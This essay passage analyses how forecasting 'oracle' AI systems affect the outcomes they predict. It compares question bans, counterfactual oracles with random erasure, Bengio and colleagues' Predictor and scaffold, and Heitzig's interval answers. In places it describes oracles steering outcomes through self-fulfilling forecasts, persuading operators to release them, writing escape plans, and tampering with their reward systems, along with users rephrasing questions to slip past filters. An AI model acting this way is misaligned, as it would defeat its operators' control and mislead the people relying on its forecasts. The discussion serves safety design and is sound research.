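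Copies matter even more for the rules about cause and sensitivity. A bitcoin forecast that one small investor reads has no effect on the price, but the same forecast from ten million copies could move it a lot. A filter that checks each conversation separately would detect no effect in any of them and let them all through. For either rule to work, "what the oracle says" has to mean what all its copies tell everyone.

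*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests that an AI might learn through feedback to think of itself as "one copy", even if nobody can define what that means. Developers could train a filter in the same way, on examples of questions to refuse. But the paper warns that nobody can be sure what a system trained this way has learned, especially when it is used in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

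### Banning a topic

The topic rule excludes the question about an AI safety law, which the wording rule allows. It still allows the bitcoin question, where the oracle's answers probably matter most. It also allows the question about P versus NP, because its subject is mathematics. In October 2026, a filter applying this rule would probably have allowed "Will the Riemann hypothesis be proved before 2027?" for the same reason, although Claude turned out to be a main cause of the answer. Extending the topic to cover everything AI might do would turn the topic rule into a rule about causes.

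The word "users" can also be too broad. If a billion people use the oracle, they may include most taxpayers, traders and voters in some countries, and nearly every question about society would then concern the oracle's users. In the table, a question therefore counts only if it concerns people as users of the oracle, such as a question about how often they consult it.

The topic rule wrongly excludes questions about settled facts, such as how many people used chatbots in 2025. It would also stop a legislator drafting an AI safety law from asking the oracle how fast AI is likely to improve, even though an accurate answer could be very useful.

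To prevent misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues propose a different kind of topic rule, which bars the public from asking about the behaviour of agents. Taken literally, it would make the system refuse five of the eight test questions, because the price of bitcoin, the election, the law, the effects of the tax and the date of a proof all depend on what agents do. The system would answer the questions about the eclipse and the rain and, if it isn't itself an agent, "What will you answer tomorrow?" The wording rule does the opposite on the last six questions.

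Fornasiere and colleagues probably don't mean the limit so literally. For example, they want their system to answer whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions, which depends on how people respond to it. On a narrower reading, users couldn't ask what an agent would do in order to get instructions. This would rule out asking how an expert chemist would make LSD, but it wouldn't rule out any of the eight questions.

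Their limit was therefore not a solution to implicit self-reference, which they discuss separately as a problem for training. But the way they would enforce it is relevant, because another copy of the system would screen questions by estimating how likely an answer was to cause harm. That copy would have to consider what people would do with the answer, which it couldn't learn from a list of topics.

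### Banning by cause

The rule about causes prohibits every question that meets the definition of implicit self-reference. If someone could apply it perfectly, it would catch all such questions, but it would exclude six of the eight examples, including most of those that people would pay to have answered. Heitzig objects to treating influence as the fault. People consult an oracle so that its answers can inform, and therefore influence, what they do. A city that asks about a water shortage wants to do something about it, and under this rule the oracle would have to refuse because its answer might help the city reduce or prevent the shortage.

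It is also hard to say when the oracle "affects" an outcome. On the strictest reading, the ban would exclude even questions about rain. Heat from the oracle's computers slightly disturbs the air, and the disturbance grows, so a month later it may rain on different days. This makes no difference to anyone's forecast, so the rule needs some threshold.

A ban could cover only questions whose outcome would have been different without the oracle, but it would then miss cases where several systems have the same effect. Suppose three rival oracles all forecast a fall in bitcoin, and any two of them have enough followers to cause a crash. If one oracle were removed, the other two would still cause the crash. The ban would therefore allow each oracle to answer, although together they caused the crash.

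Even when the test works, a refusal may achieve very little. Refusing to forecast the date of a proof would have left Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis in place and the person asking without a forecast. When the oracle's influence comes from its presence, an answer that accounts for that influence is more useful than no answer.

### Banning by sensitivity

The sensitivity rule is narrower because it applies only to the effect of the answer. It would have allowed the question about the Riemann hypothesis, where Claude's influence came from its presence rather than from its answer. The rule doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an answer that ignored that influence could still have been badly wrong.

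A fixed limit in percentage points also treats all events alike, however unlikely they are. With a limit of 10 points, the oracle could give an answer that raised the chance of a war from 0.1% to 1%. Bengio and colleagues avoid this with a guardrail that compares the odds of a specified harm if the system answers with the odds if it does not. The guardrail withholds the answer if the logarithm of the odds rises by more than a set amount. In the war example, the odds rise about tenfold, although the probability rises by less than one point.

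This guardrail resembles a sensitivity rule, but it is meant to prevent harm rather than self-reference. It would permit a forecast that moved the price of bitcoin unless the operators had listed such a move as a harm.

Any sensitivity rule requires somebody to estimate the reaction function. In the model that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the person employing the forecaster doesn't know this function, so the operator lacks the information needed to enforce the ban.

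The operator could try to estimate the function from records of the oracle's past forecasts and their outcomes, but *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) proves that such records aren't enough in general. Suppose an oracle works out a bank's risk entirely from its accounts. Banks with identical accounts then always get the same forecast, so the records can't show how often identical banks fail after different forecasts. If banks with a forecast of 10% failed more often than banks with a forecast of 5%, nobody could tell from the records how much of the difference came from the forecasts.

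Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar problem with systems that warn schools which students may drop out. A good system identifies students at high risk and leads the school to help them, which lowers that risk. The flagged students might still drop out more often than the rest, so somebody looking only at the records could conclude that the warnings had no effect.

Rounding can help reveal a forecast's effect. If the oracle rounds its forecasts to the nearest 10 points, a bank whose risk it calculates as 14.9% gets a forecast of 10%, and one whose risk it calculates as 15.1% gets 20%. The banks are almost identical, so a large difference in how often such pairs fail probably comes from the forecasts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* identifies this kind of discreteness as one condition under which data can reveal a forecast's effect. This method requires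 many similar cases, so it might work for banks but can't work for the 2028 election. Heitzig lists the general problem as unsolved, because we can observe only the outcome that follows the forecast the oracle actually makes.

An operator could instead ask the oracle, "How would the price of bitcoin respond to each forecast you might give?" The wording rule forbids this question because it mentions the oracle and its answers. An operator who wanted both rules would at least have to exempt such questions from the first in order to apply the second.

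Bengio and colleagues build their system to answer questions of this kind. Its query language includes statements about its own published forecasts, statements about its forecasts of those statements, and so on without limit. They suggest teaching the system how its answers affect outcomes by creating small artificial situations in which a forecast influences the result, then adding the data to its training set.

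A separate system could estimate the reaction function instead, so that the oracle would not need to model itself. But that system would have to model the oracle, including who was using it, how far they trusted it and what its copies were telling them. Any sensitivity rule requires the oracle, another machine or the operator to do this modeling.

### What a refusal tells people

Users can also learn something from a refusal. Heitzig treats a refusal as one more possible report, which people react to like any other. This is a particular problem for the sensitivity rule.

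Suppose a sound bank will survive almost any forecast the oracle makes, while a bad forecast could ruin a weak one. The oracle will answer questions about the sound bank, because its answer will hardly affect what happens, and refuse questions about the weak one. Depositors would soon notice the pattern, and a refusal could then start the run that the rule was supposed to prevent.

The operators could hide the difference by refusing questions about any bank. That would make the rule partly a topic ban, and users would lose the harmless forecasts too.

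### Asking something else instead

Users who can't ask a forbidden question can often get the answer from permitted ones. Suppose the topic rule stops an investor from asking whether the oracle's developer will build a new data centre. The investor asks instead about the share price of a company that supplies the developer with cooling equipment. If each share will be worth $120 with the data centre and $80 without it, a forecast average price of $110 implies a 75% chance that the developer will build it, since 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = 110. Other things would also affect the price, but the investor could combine forecasts for several suppliers.

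The same method works for questions about the oracle's future. "Will your operators shut you down by June?" could be replaced with "How much electricity will the building at this address use in June?" Neither the wording rule nor the topic rule would exclude the second question unless the filter had information about what was in the building.

Both replacements still depend on the oracle. The ban has turned explicit self-reference into implicit self-reference, which is harder for the operators to notice. If the operators had allowed the original questions, they could at least have searched their records for those questions and reviewed the answers.

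The rules about cause and sensitivity are harder to get round in this way, because the supplier's share price may itself depend on the oracle. But they don't exclude questions about settled facts. "How many bad loans did this bank hold at the end of last year?" has the same answer whatever the oracle does, so all four rules permit it. A depositor who reads the answer may still withdraw their money, and if enough others do the same, the bank may fail.

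Answers to mathematical questions can have even larger effects. Whether a certain encryption method has a weakness doesn't depend on any oracle, so all four rules would allow that question. When AI models found such weaknesses in 2026, the government's warning probably caused much of bitcoin's sharp fall that week. Even a well-designed ban on self-reference can only limit how often an oracle has to forecast its own effects, and its answers can still affect the world.

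### What a partial ban can still do

The wording rule still has uses. It removes direct paradoxes such as "Will you answer no?", and although a coin toss can resolve some of these, users lose little by being unable to ask them. It also stops people from asking the oracle to plan about itself. An oracle with no wish to escape might still write an excellent escape plan if asked, and a careless or malicious employee might carry it out. Refusing "How could you persuade us to release you?" prevents the easiest version of this and has little downside.

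*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers why anybody should build a box for a superintelligent oracle if the oracle could talk its way out. It argues that "Precautions are useful, even if they are imperfect", since a box at least closes off the other ways of escaping. The same argument supports the wording rule, as long as the operators can still ask their own questions about safety and energy use. The rule becomes harmful if they believe it has dealt with implicit self-reference and stop looking for it.

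A rough filter may also be good enough when the oracle's influence is small. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under the squared penalty, the best-scoring forecast for a yes-or-no question with a slope of 0.08 has an error of at most 4 percentage points. Even an oracle that chose its forecasts only to maximize its score would then be within about 4.3 points of the correct forecast. Heitzig proves that when the answer doesn't affect the outcome at all, the self-consistent answer is the ordinary forecast, so such questions don't need filtering.

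To use such a filter, operators need only an upper limit on the oracle's influence, which they can sometimes get from simple arithmetic. If an oracle has 1,000 users in a state where the leading candidates are likely to finish 50,000 votes apart, its forecasts almost certainly can't change the result there, unless one of the users is unusually powerful. Operators could let the oracle answer questions about such elections and refuse only questions where a forecast could strongly affect the outcome, such as those about the solvency of banks.

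They would have to review these limits as the oracle became more popular. If 50% rather than 13% of one candidate's supporters followed its forecasts, the slope in the earlier election example would go from about −0.08 to about −0.3, and the largest possible error would rise from 4 points to about 16.

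## Asking what would happen without the answer, or with it

Operators who don't want to refuse a question about bitcoin can change the question. They can ask what bitcoin will cost if nobody reads the forecast, or if everybody reads a forecast of $50,000. Both are *counterfactual questions*, which ask what would happen under a stated assumption.

### A blank page

In a 2012 forum discussion, a commenter suggested that an oracle should forecast what would happen if it answered with a blank sheet of paper. For the bank whose risk of failure is q(p) = 0.04 + 0.6p after a forecast of p, the answer would be 4%, assuming that a blank page worries depositors no more than a forecast of 0%. The oracle doesn't have to look for a forecast that stays correct after people read it, because it is forecasting what would happen if they saw only a blank page.

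The commenter accepted that some forecasts would then be wrong, but thought this would make little difference to most questions people care about. As a safeguard, the oracle could also forecast the future in which it gives its real answer, withhold that second forecast, and print a warning if the two differed by more than a set amount. But the oracle would again have to predict how people will react to its answer, which the blank page was supposed to avoid. The warning could also do harm. Depositors who read that their reaction might make the forecast about their bank wrong could well conclude that a run was coming.

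Like a refusal, a blank page can start a bank run if depositors take it as bad news, and the forecast would have to allow for that. The problem goes away if blank pages appear at random.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke turned this idea into a way of training an oracle, which they call the counterfactual oracle. They wanted to protect users from an oracle that would say anything to get released, so their procedure gives no reward for any answer that people read:

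1. The oracle answers a question, such as what a share will cost in three months.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure is rare, with a chance of, say, 1 in 100.
3. If the answer survives, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read what it wrote.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automated system waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

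The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

Here F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. I_E equals 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle can therefore raise its expected reward only by scoring well when its answer is erased, and its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given the erasure E.

This fixes the scoring rule, because an answer that nobody reads can't make the outcome more certain. In the bank example, the oracle scores best by answering 4%, whereas an oracle that optimized its score on published forecasts would announce 0%.

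The same reasoning applies to escape attempts. The oracle is rewarded only for answers the operators don't read, and an unread answer can't persuade them to release it. This protection depends on the automated system, because an oracle that could deceive or tamper with that system would have another way to earn rewards.

The method restricts what people can ask. Somebody who wants to know whether a medical treatment works will get a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The method is also slow. With a 1 in 100 chance of erasure, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 graded answers. US presidential elections would supply one graded answer about every 400 years, so the oracle would have to learn about elections from other questions.

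Random erasure solves the problem with the blank page. The draw doesn't depend on the bank, so depositors can't infer anything about the bank from a missing forecast.

Erasing an answer removes that answer's effect, but not the effect of the oracle's presence. When the draw erases a bitcoin forecast, the fund that replaced its analysts with the oracle is still trading, and people still remember what the oracle told them last week. This helps accuracy. Suppose someone had asked the oracle in October 2026 whether anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2027. Erasing its forecast wouldn't have stopped Alpöge and Claude, so a good forecast would still have had to account for their work.

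### Asking again, or asking somebody else

People whose answer has been erased will want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, even if the second question goes to a different oracle. To see why, suppose the depositors in the bank example always ask a second counterfactual oracle after an erasure, and give up if the draw erases its answer too.

The second oracle earns a reward only when both answers disappear, so its answer is 4%. The first earns a reward whenever its own answer disappears. In 99 of 100 such cases, people then read the second oracle's 4%, which raises the risk to 6.4%. The first oracle's answer is therefore just under 6.4%, which is no longer a forecast of the risk when people see no forecast. If the depositors were willing to ask a third time, the first answer would be about 7.8%. With more repeats, it would approach 10%, the forecast that stays correct after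 publication.

There is only one such forecast for this bank, so the drift does limited harm. When there are several, asking repeatedly can bring back the self-fulfilling forecasts that erasure was meant to prevent. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to ask again anyway, perhaps in different words. Related questions can cause the same problem, because people can work out much of a missing forecast from the replies.

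In *Oracle paper*, a forum thread about the design, one reader proposed that the oracle should assume people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one. Then nobody would have to stop a user, Alice, from asking again. Someone replied that if each answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being erased and Alice asks five times, all five are erased once in ten billion cases. Every forecast would describe that unlikely world, in which Alice is by now very frustrated and may be behaving oddly. The respondent preferred to discourage repeated questions.

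Rival oracles can cause the same problem even if nobody asks twice. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own answer, but accounts for people reading the other's. The two forecasts settle only at a fixed point, as they would if neither company had used erasure.

More oracles make this worse. Suppose each of several oracles forecasts a world that lacks only itself, and depositors react to the others' forecasts. Each oracle then puts the bank's risk at 6.4% if there are two oracles, and at about 9.2% if there are five. Companies could avoid this by sharing one random draw, so that all their answers on a topic were withheld together, but they would also have to ask the same questions at the same time. That seems unrealistic for the price of bitcoin, which many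 companies and private traders have systems to forecast.

### A forecast for the wrong world

Even when erasure works perfectly, the forecast describes a world in which nobody read it. Heitzig objects that people do read the answer. A founder who asks about her startup wants to know what will happen now that she and her investors have heard the forecast, but the counterfactual oracle predicts what would have happened if they hadn't.

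Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this gap with their 26 invented companies, whose profits would range from 0 to 25 if nobody read the forecasts. They trained a small neural network on erased cases only. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts didn't. For a company that would make 20 if nobody read the forecast, the network correctly learned to forecast 20, and readers then pushed the profit up to 26. Across all the companies, a perfectly trained network's published forecasts would be too low by 3.75 on average.

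Sometimes it is more useful to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. A city council deciding whether to ration water needs to know how likely a shortage is if nobody does anything. For q(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, the counterfactual oracle gives that chance as 90%, and the council should be pleased if it falls to 18% in response to the forecast. The forecast does harm when people mistake it for a prediction of what will happen. A depositor who reads that the bank has a 4% chance of failing, and doesn't realise that other depositors are reading it too, will underestimate the danger by more than a third.

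A forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it can be closer to the actual outcome than a self-consistent forecast. Armstrong later simulated an oracle that predicts a number between −5 and 5, and whose predictions affect both the average result and how much the results vary. His counterfactual oracle soon learned to predict 1. By his formulas, publishing 1 gives results that average 2, with an expected squared error of 2. A simpler oracle predicted the average of past results, ignoring its own influence. In 69% of runs it settled at 4, a fixed point, so its predictions were right on average, but the results varied so much that its expected squared error was 16.

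The question could also suppose that the oracle itself is absent, as well as its answer. This would remove the effect of the oracle's presence too, but Rubi and Johannes think that people who badly want an answer and have no oracle will build one. The original oracle then has to forecast what the replacement would say, and the replacement faces the same task, so the chain can end in a fixed point again.

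To stop this, the oracle could suppose that nobody can build an oracle. That world is safe from self-fulfilling forecasts, but it may be very unlike ours. Rubi and Johannes think it could still produce useful research on AI safety, though not good policies for delaying advanced AI. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to suppose this, because an operator can erase answers at random but can't randomly make oracles impossible and see what happens. It's also unclear which machines the supposition should remove, since ordinary trading programs also make forecasts that come true because other programs act on them.

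Rubi and Johannes suggest a milder version, in which a simple device that always gives the same fixed probabilities replaces the oracle, so that people in the imagined world have something to consult and the chain stops after one step. A forum commenter suggested another mild version, in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. This would leave the data centres in place and give nobody a reason to build a replacement, but it is just as hard to train for.

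A forum critic of Scientist AI, the LawZero project behind the Predictor, raised a more practical objection to leaving the oracle out. A world without the oracle also lacks its demand for chips and electricity, and the scientists in its laboratory have other jobs. The critic thought these differences would affect the economy and the weather, though the economic effects might even out. Forecasters can safely ignore the effects on the weather, but the economic effects are harder to dismiss. They may hardly matter for a country's income tax revenue, but they could matter for the price of advanced chips, or of electricity near a large data centre, because the oracle and its competitors could be among the main customers.

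The critic also thought that a system that ignores the effects of its words will predict less accurately, since people want its predictions in order to act on them. This is a fair criticism of any oracle that leaves its own answer out of the situation it predicts, but it doesn't apply to the design LawZero published in 2026, which includes the answer.

### Treating a published forecast as an intervention

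Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to answer questions such as "How likely is this bank to fail if the system publishes a forecast of 10%?" The Predictor has to treat the 10% as an *intervention*, a figure somebody sets from outside, rather than as evidence about the bank.

A newspaper reader who sees a trusted oracle forecast 10% may reasonably infer that the bank has made bad loans, since that would explain the figure. If the Predictor drew the same inference from a figure it was only imagining, it could conclude that the bank had made bad loans simply because it had considered a high forecast. The design therefore lets an imagined forecast change the Predictor's beliefs about what happens afterwards, such as how many depositors will withdraw their money, but not its beliefs about loans the bank has already made.

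Under a separate rule, the Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and nothing that results from publishing its forecasts can enter the same training run. If the bank fails, the failure may appear in the records for a later version as an ordinary fact. Developers also may not choose between versions of the Predictor by checking which one's published forecasts came true, so they don't favor a version for causing the bank failures it predicts.

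Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of a move up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so an oracle can choose among them to steer the number without losing accuracy. For example, it could push the number toward 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above.

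Bengio and colleagues use a symmetry condition as a safeguard. If two futures are equally likely beforehand and differ only by a relabelling, such as swapping up and down, the Predictor must treat them alike. It then can't pull the number towards 10 from every starting point, because it would have to pull equally towards −10. It can still pull the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. They acknowledge this gap, and also that it is difficult to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training met the condition.

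The rule against choosing versions by their published record may be the hardest to keep, because customers select in the same way when they move to the company with the best record. The guarantee also covers only a single Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave to future work what happens when several interact.

### Who chooses the forecast

A Predictor that estimates what would follow each possible forecast doesn't choose which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues give that job to a *scaffold*, ordinary software around the Predictor. In the bank example, the scaffold might query the Predictor about publishing 4% and get back a risk of 6.4%. It then tries other figures until it reaches 10%, where the Predictor's estimate, assuming everybody reads the forecast, is also 10%.

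This step is still needed when training lets no signal pass back through a forecast's effect on the world. Treutlein and Hudson (the Johannes and Rubi of the stock market example) studied such training in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* and found that the oracle still ends up at fixed points. The training removes the oracle's reason to tell depositors 0% when the self-consistent forecast is 10%, but if there are several self-consistent forecasts, something still has to determine which one people hear.

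Bengio and colleagues' design requires the choice to follow written rules that outsiders can audit. The rules may favour, for instance, the candidate with the smallest remaining inconsistency or the one with the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. In the newspaper's bank run, where 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct, choosing the lowest chance of harm would mean answering 10%, and few people would object.

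If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. For the bank that a regulator rescues when its forecast chance of failure reaches 50%, the closest forecast is exactly 50%. That forecast triggers the rescue and is wrong by 50 percentage points. Choosing forecasts only for consistency therefore leads to the bank's rescue, although nobody wrote the rule for that purpose.

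An audited rule makes the choice visible but not neutral. Nearly everyone wants to prevent a bank run. But a higher bitcoin price helps sellers and hurts buyers, and a forecast that favours one presidential candidate harms the other, so whoever writes the rule for such questions may be deciding who benefits.

All of this depends on the Predictor answering "if" questions well. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training questions of the form "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q", for many values of q, and they concede that evaluating these accurately is an open problem. Only one q is output each time, so only the answer for that q can be tested against what happens.

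Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this by requiring each future event to follow a causal mechanism already at work in past events. The Predictor could then use depositors' past reactions to credit ratings and newspaper stories to predict how they would react to an oracle. This seems reasonable for a new oracle that few people trust, but much less so for one with a billion users and an excellent record, because no earlier forecaster has been in that position.

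### Reporting a range

Heitzig's example of a startup founder shows most clearly why choosing between correct forecasts is a decision. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct once announced, though 80% is an unstable tipping point between the other two. The choice of forecast largely determines whether the founder succeeds.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a system could pick the prediction that commits it to the least about the future. Heitzig turns a similar thought into an exact rule. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, and a fixed procedure determines what goes into the set:

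1. Begin with an empty answer, which gives the founder no information. Her chance of success is then 40%, so 40% goes into the set.
2. Work out what would happen if the oracle announced 40%. Her chance would be 31%, so 31% goes in too.
3. Consider every answer that the oracle could make from these figures. Announcing "31%" would give her a 23% chance, and announcing "31% or 40%" would give her about 27%. Both results go in.
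4. Continue until no answer made from figures in the set leads to a chance outside it.

The result is the smallest set that accounts for the reactions to all its parts. Mathematicians call it a *least fixed point*, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one exists, even when reactions jump, as they do at a regulator's threshold. The oracle has no choice to make at any step, and the procedure doesn't use any judgment about whether success is better than failure.

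For the founder, the procedure gives every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. Because this set has gaps, Heitzig suggests allowing only intervals, and the founder's interval runs from 10% to 40%. In his example, people react to the middle of a range, and a wide range also moves the outcome back towards 40%. If the oracle announces "10% to 40%", her chance is about 22%, which is inside the range.

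When a higher forecast always makes the event more likely, the interval usually runs from the probability with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated revision would reach from there. For the bank, it is 4% to 10%. The counterfactual oracle reports the lower end, and Bengio and colleagues' scaffold would publish the upper end.

The table compares the designs on the assumption that people react to the middle of an interval. It includes the extra pull towards 40% in the founder's case.

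| | Bank failure | Water shortage | Founder's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast if nobody reads it | 4% | 90% | 40% |
| Chance after people read that forecast | 6.4% | 18% | 31% |
| Forecasts that stay correct | 10% | 50% | 10%, 80% or 90% |
| Heitzig's interval | 4% to 10% | 18% to 90% | 10% to 40% |
| Chance after people read the interval | 8.2% | 46.8% | 22% |

The drawback is that the answer can be vague. The interval for the water shortage covers 72 percentage points, although a single forecast of 50% would be correct. The chance of a shortage is 90% with no forecast, and announcing 90% reduces it to 18%, so the interval has to include both figures and everything between them. For the bank that a regulator rescues if the forecast reaches 50%, the interval is 0% to 100%. Giving that interval is honest, since no single forecast would be correct, but a depositor learns only that the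 outcome depends on the oracle's answer.

A range can still help someone who needs to be careful. A guardrail could block a forecast if the lower end of its estimated risk was too high, allow it if the upper end was acceptable, and pass the rest to a human.

Heitzig's procedure also leaves some decisions to the designers. The founder's interval leaves out 80% and 90% because it starts from 40%, and revisions from there never get past 80%. Heitzig describes a more even-handed version that includes all the self-consistent forecasts from the beginning. It reports 10% to 90%, after which her chance is about 41%, nearly twice as high. He leaves open which version is better. The designers would still have to choose one in advance, before they knew whose startup it would affect, which is a real improvement on leaving the choice to the oracle.

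The starting point matters just as much. If the founder's chance with no forecast were 79%, the interval would be 10% to 79%, but at 81% it would be 81% to 90%. An oracle with a motive to steer could change the whole answer by misjudging the starting point by two percentage points. To guard against this, operators could adapt the counterfactual oracle's method, sometimes withholding answers at random and checking what happened.

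Answers are harder to compute for questions with many possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, the shortcut needs only a list of successive revisions. With more outcomes, the answer becomes a region in several dimensions, which Heitzig approximates using flat boundaries that face in a fixed list of directions. For a question with five outcomes, which has four free probabilities, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes about 3.4 billion directions. A practical system might work with far fewer, but it would lose that guarantee.

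### Accuracy, steering and self-reference

Each design deals differently with the two ways in which an oracle can affect an outcome.

| Design | Accuracy after publication | Where steering could come in | Effect of presence | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Wrong by however much readers react | Repeated questions and rival oracles | Included | Left out |
| Supposing that no oracles are possible | Depends on how different that world is | Unclear, as nobody knows how to train it | Left out | Left out |
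| Bengio and colleagues' scaffold | Good if the Predictor judges reactions well | The rule for choosing between forecasts | Included | Included |
| Heitzig's interval | Good on the same condition, but sometimes vague | The starting point and the choice of version | Included | Included, as a range |

Which forecast of the bitcoin price a user needs depends on what they intend to do. A central bank deciding whether to calm the market needs to know what the price would be if nobody heard the forecast. A trader who will buy or sell after everyone else has read the forecast needs one that stays correct after they react to it. The difference between the two figures would be useful to both users because it shows how much the forecast itself is expected to change the price. An operator could publish both figures with clear labels, but the second would have to account for how readers react to seeing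 both.

When hardly anyone reacts to the forecast, as with next month's rain, the designs that keep the oracle in the world all give nearly the same answer. An operator could therefore use any of them without first deciding whether the question was self-referential.

None of these designs helps much with a question about the answer itself, such as "Will your answer to this question be below 50%?" Erasing the answer prevents people from reading it, but this outcome doesn't depend on whether anyone reads it. The automated system would compare the erased answer with itself, and the oracle's best answer would be 50%, which would be wrong by 50 points. A scaffold that minimizes inconsistency would also publish 50%, and Heitzig's interval would be 0% to 100%. A ban on questions that name the oracle would exclude this one, so the ban and the counterfactual oracle cover different questions, and an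 operator could use both.
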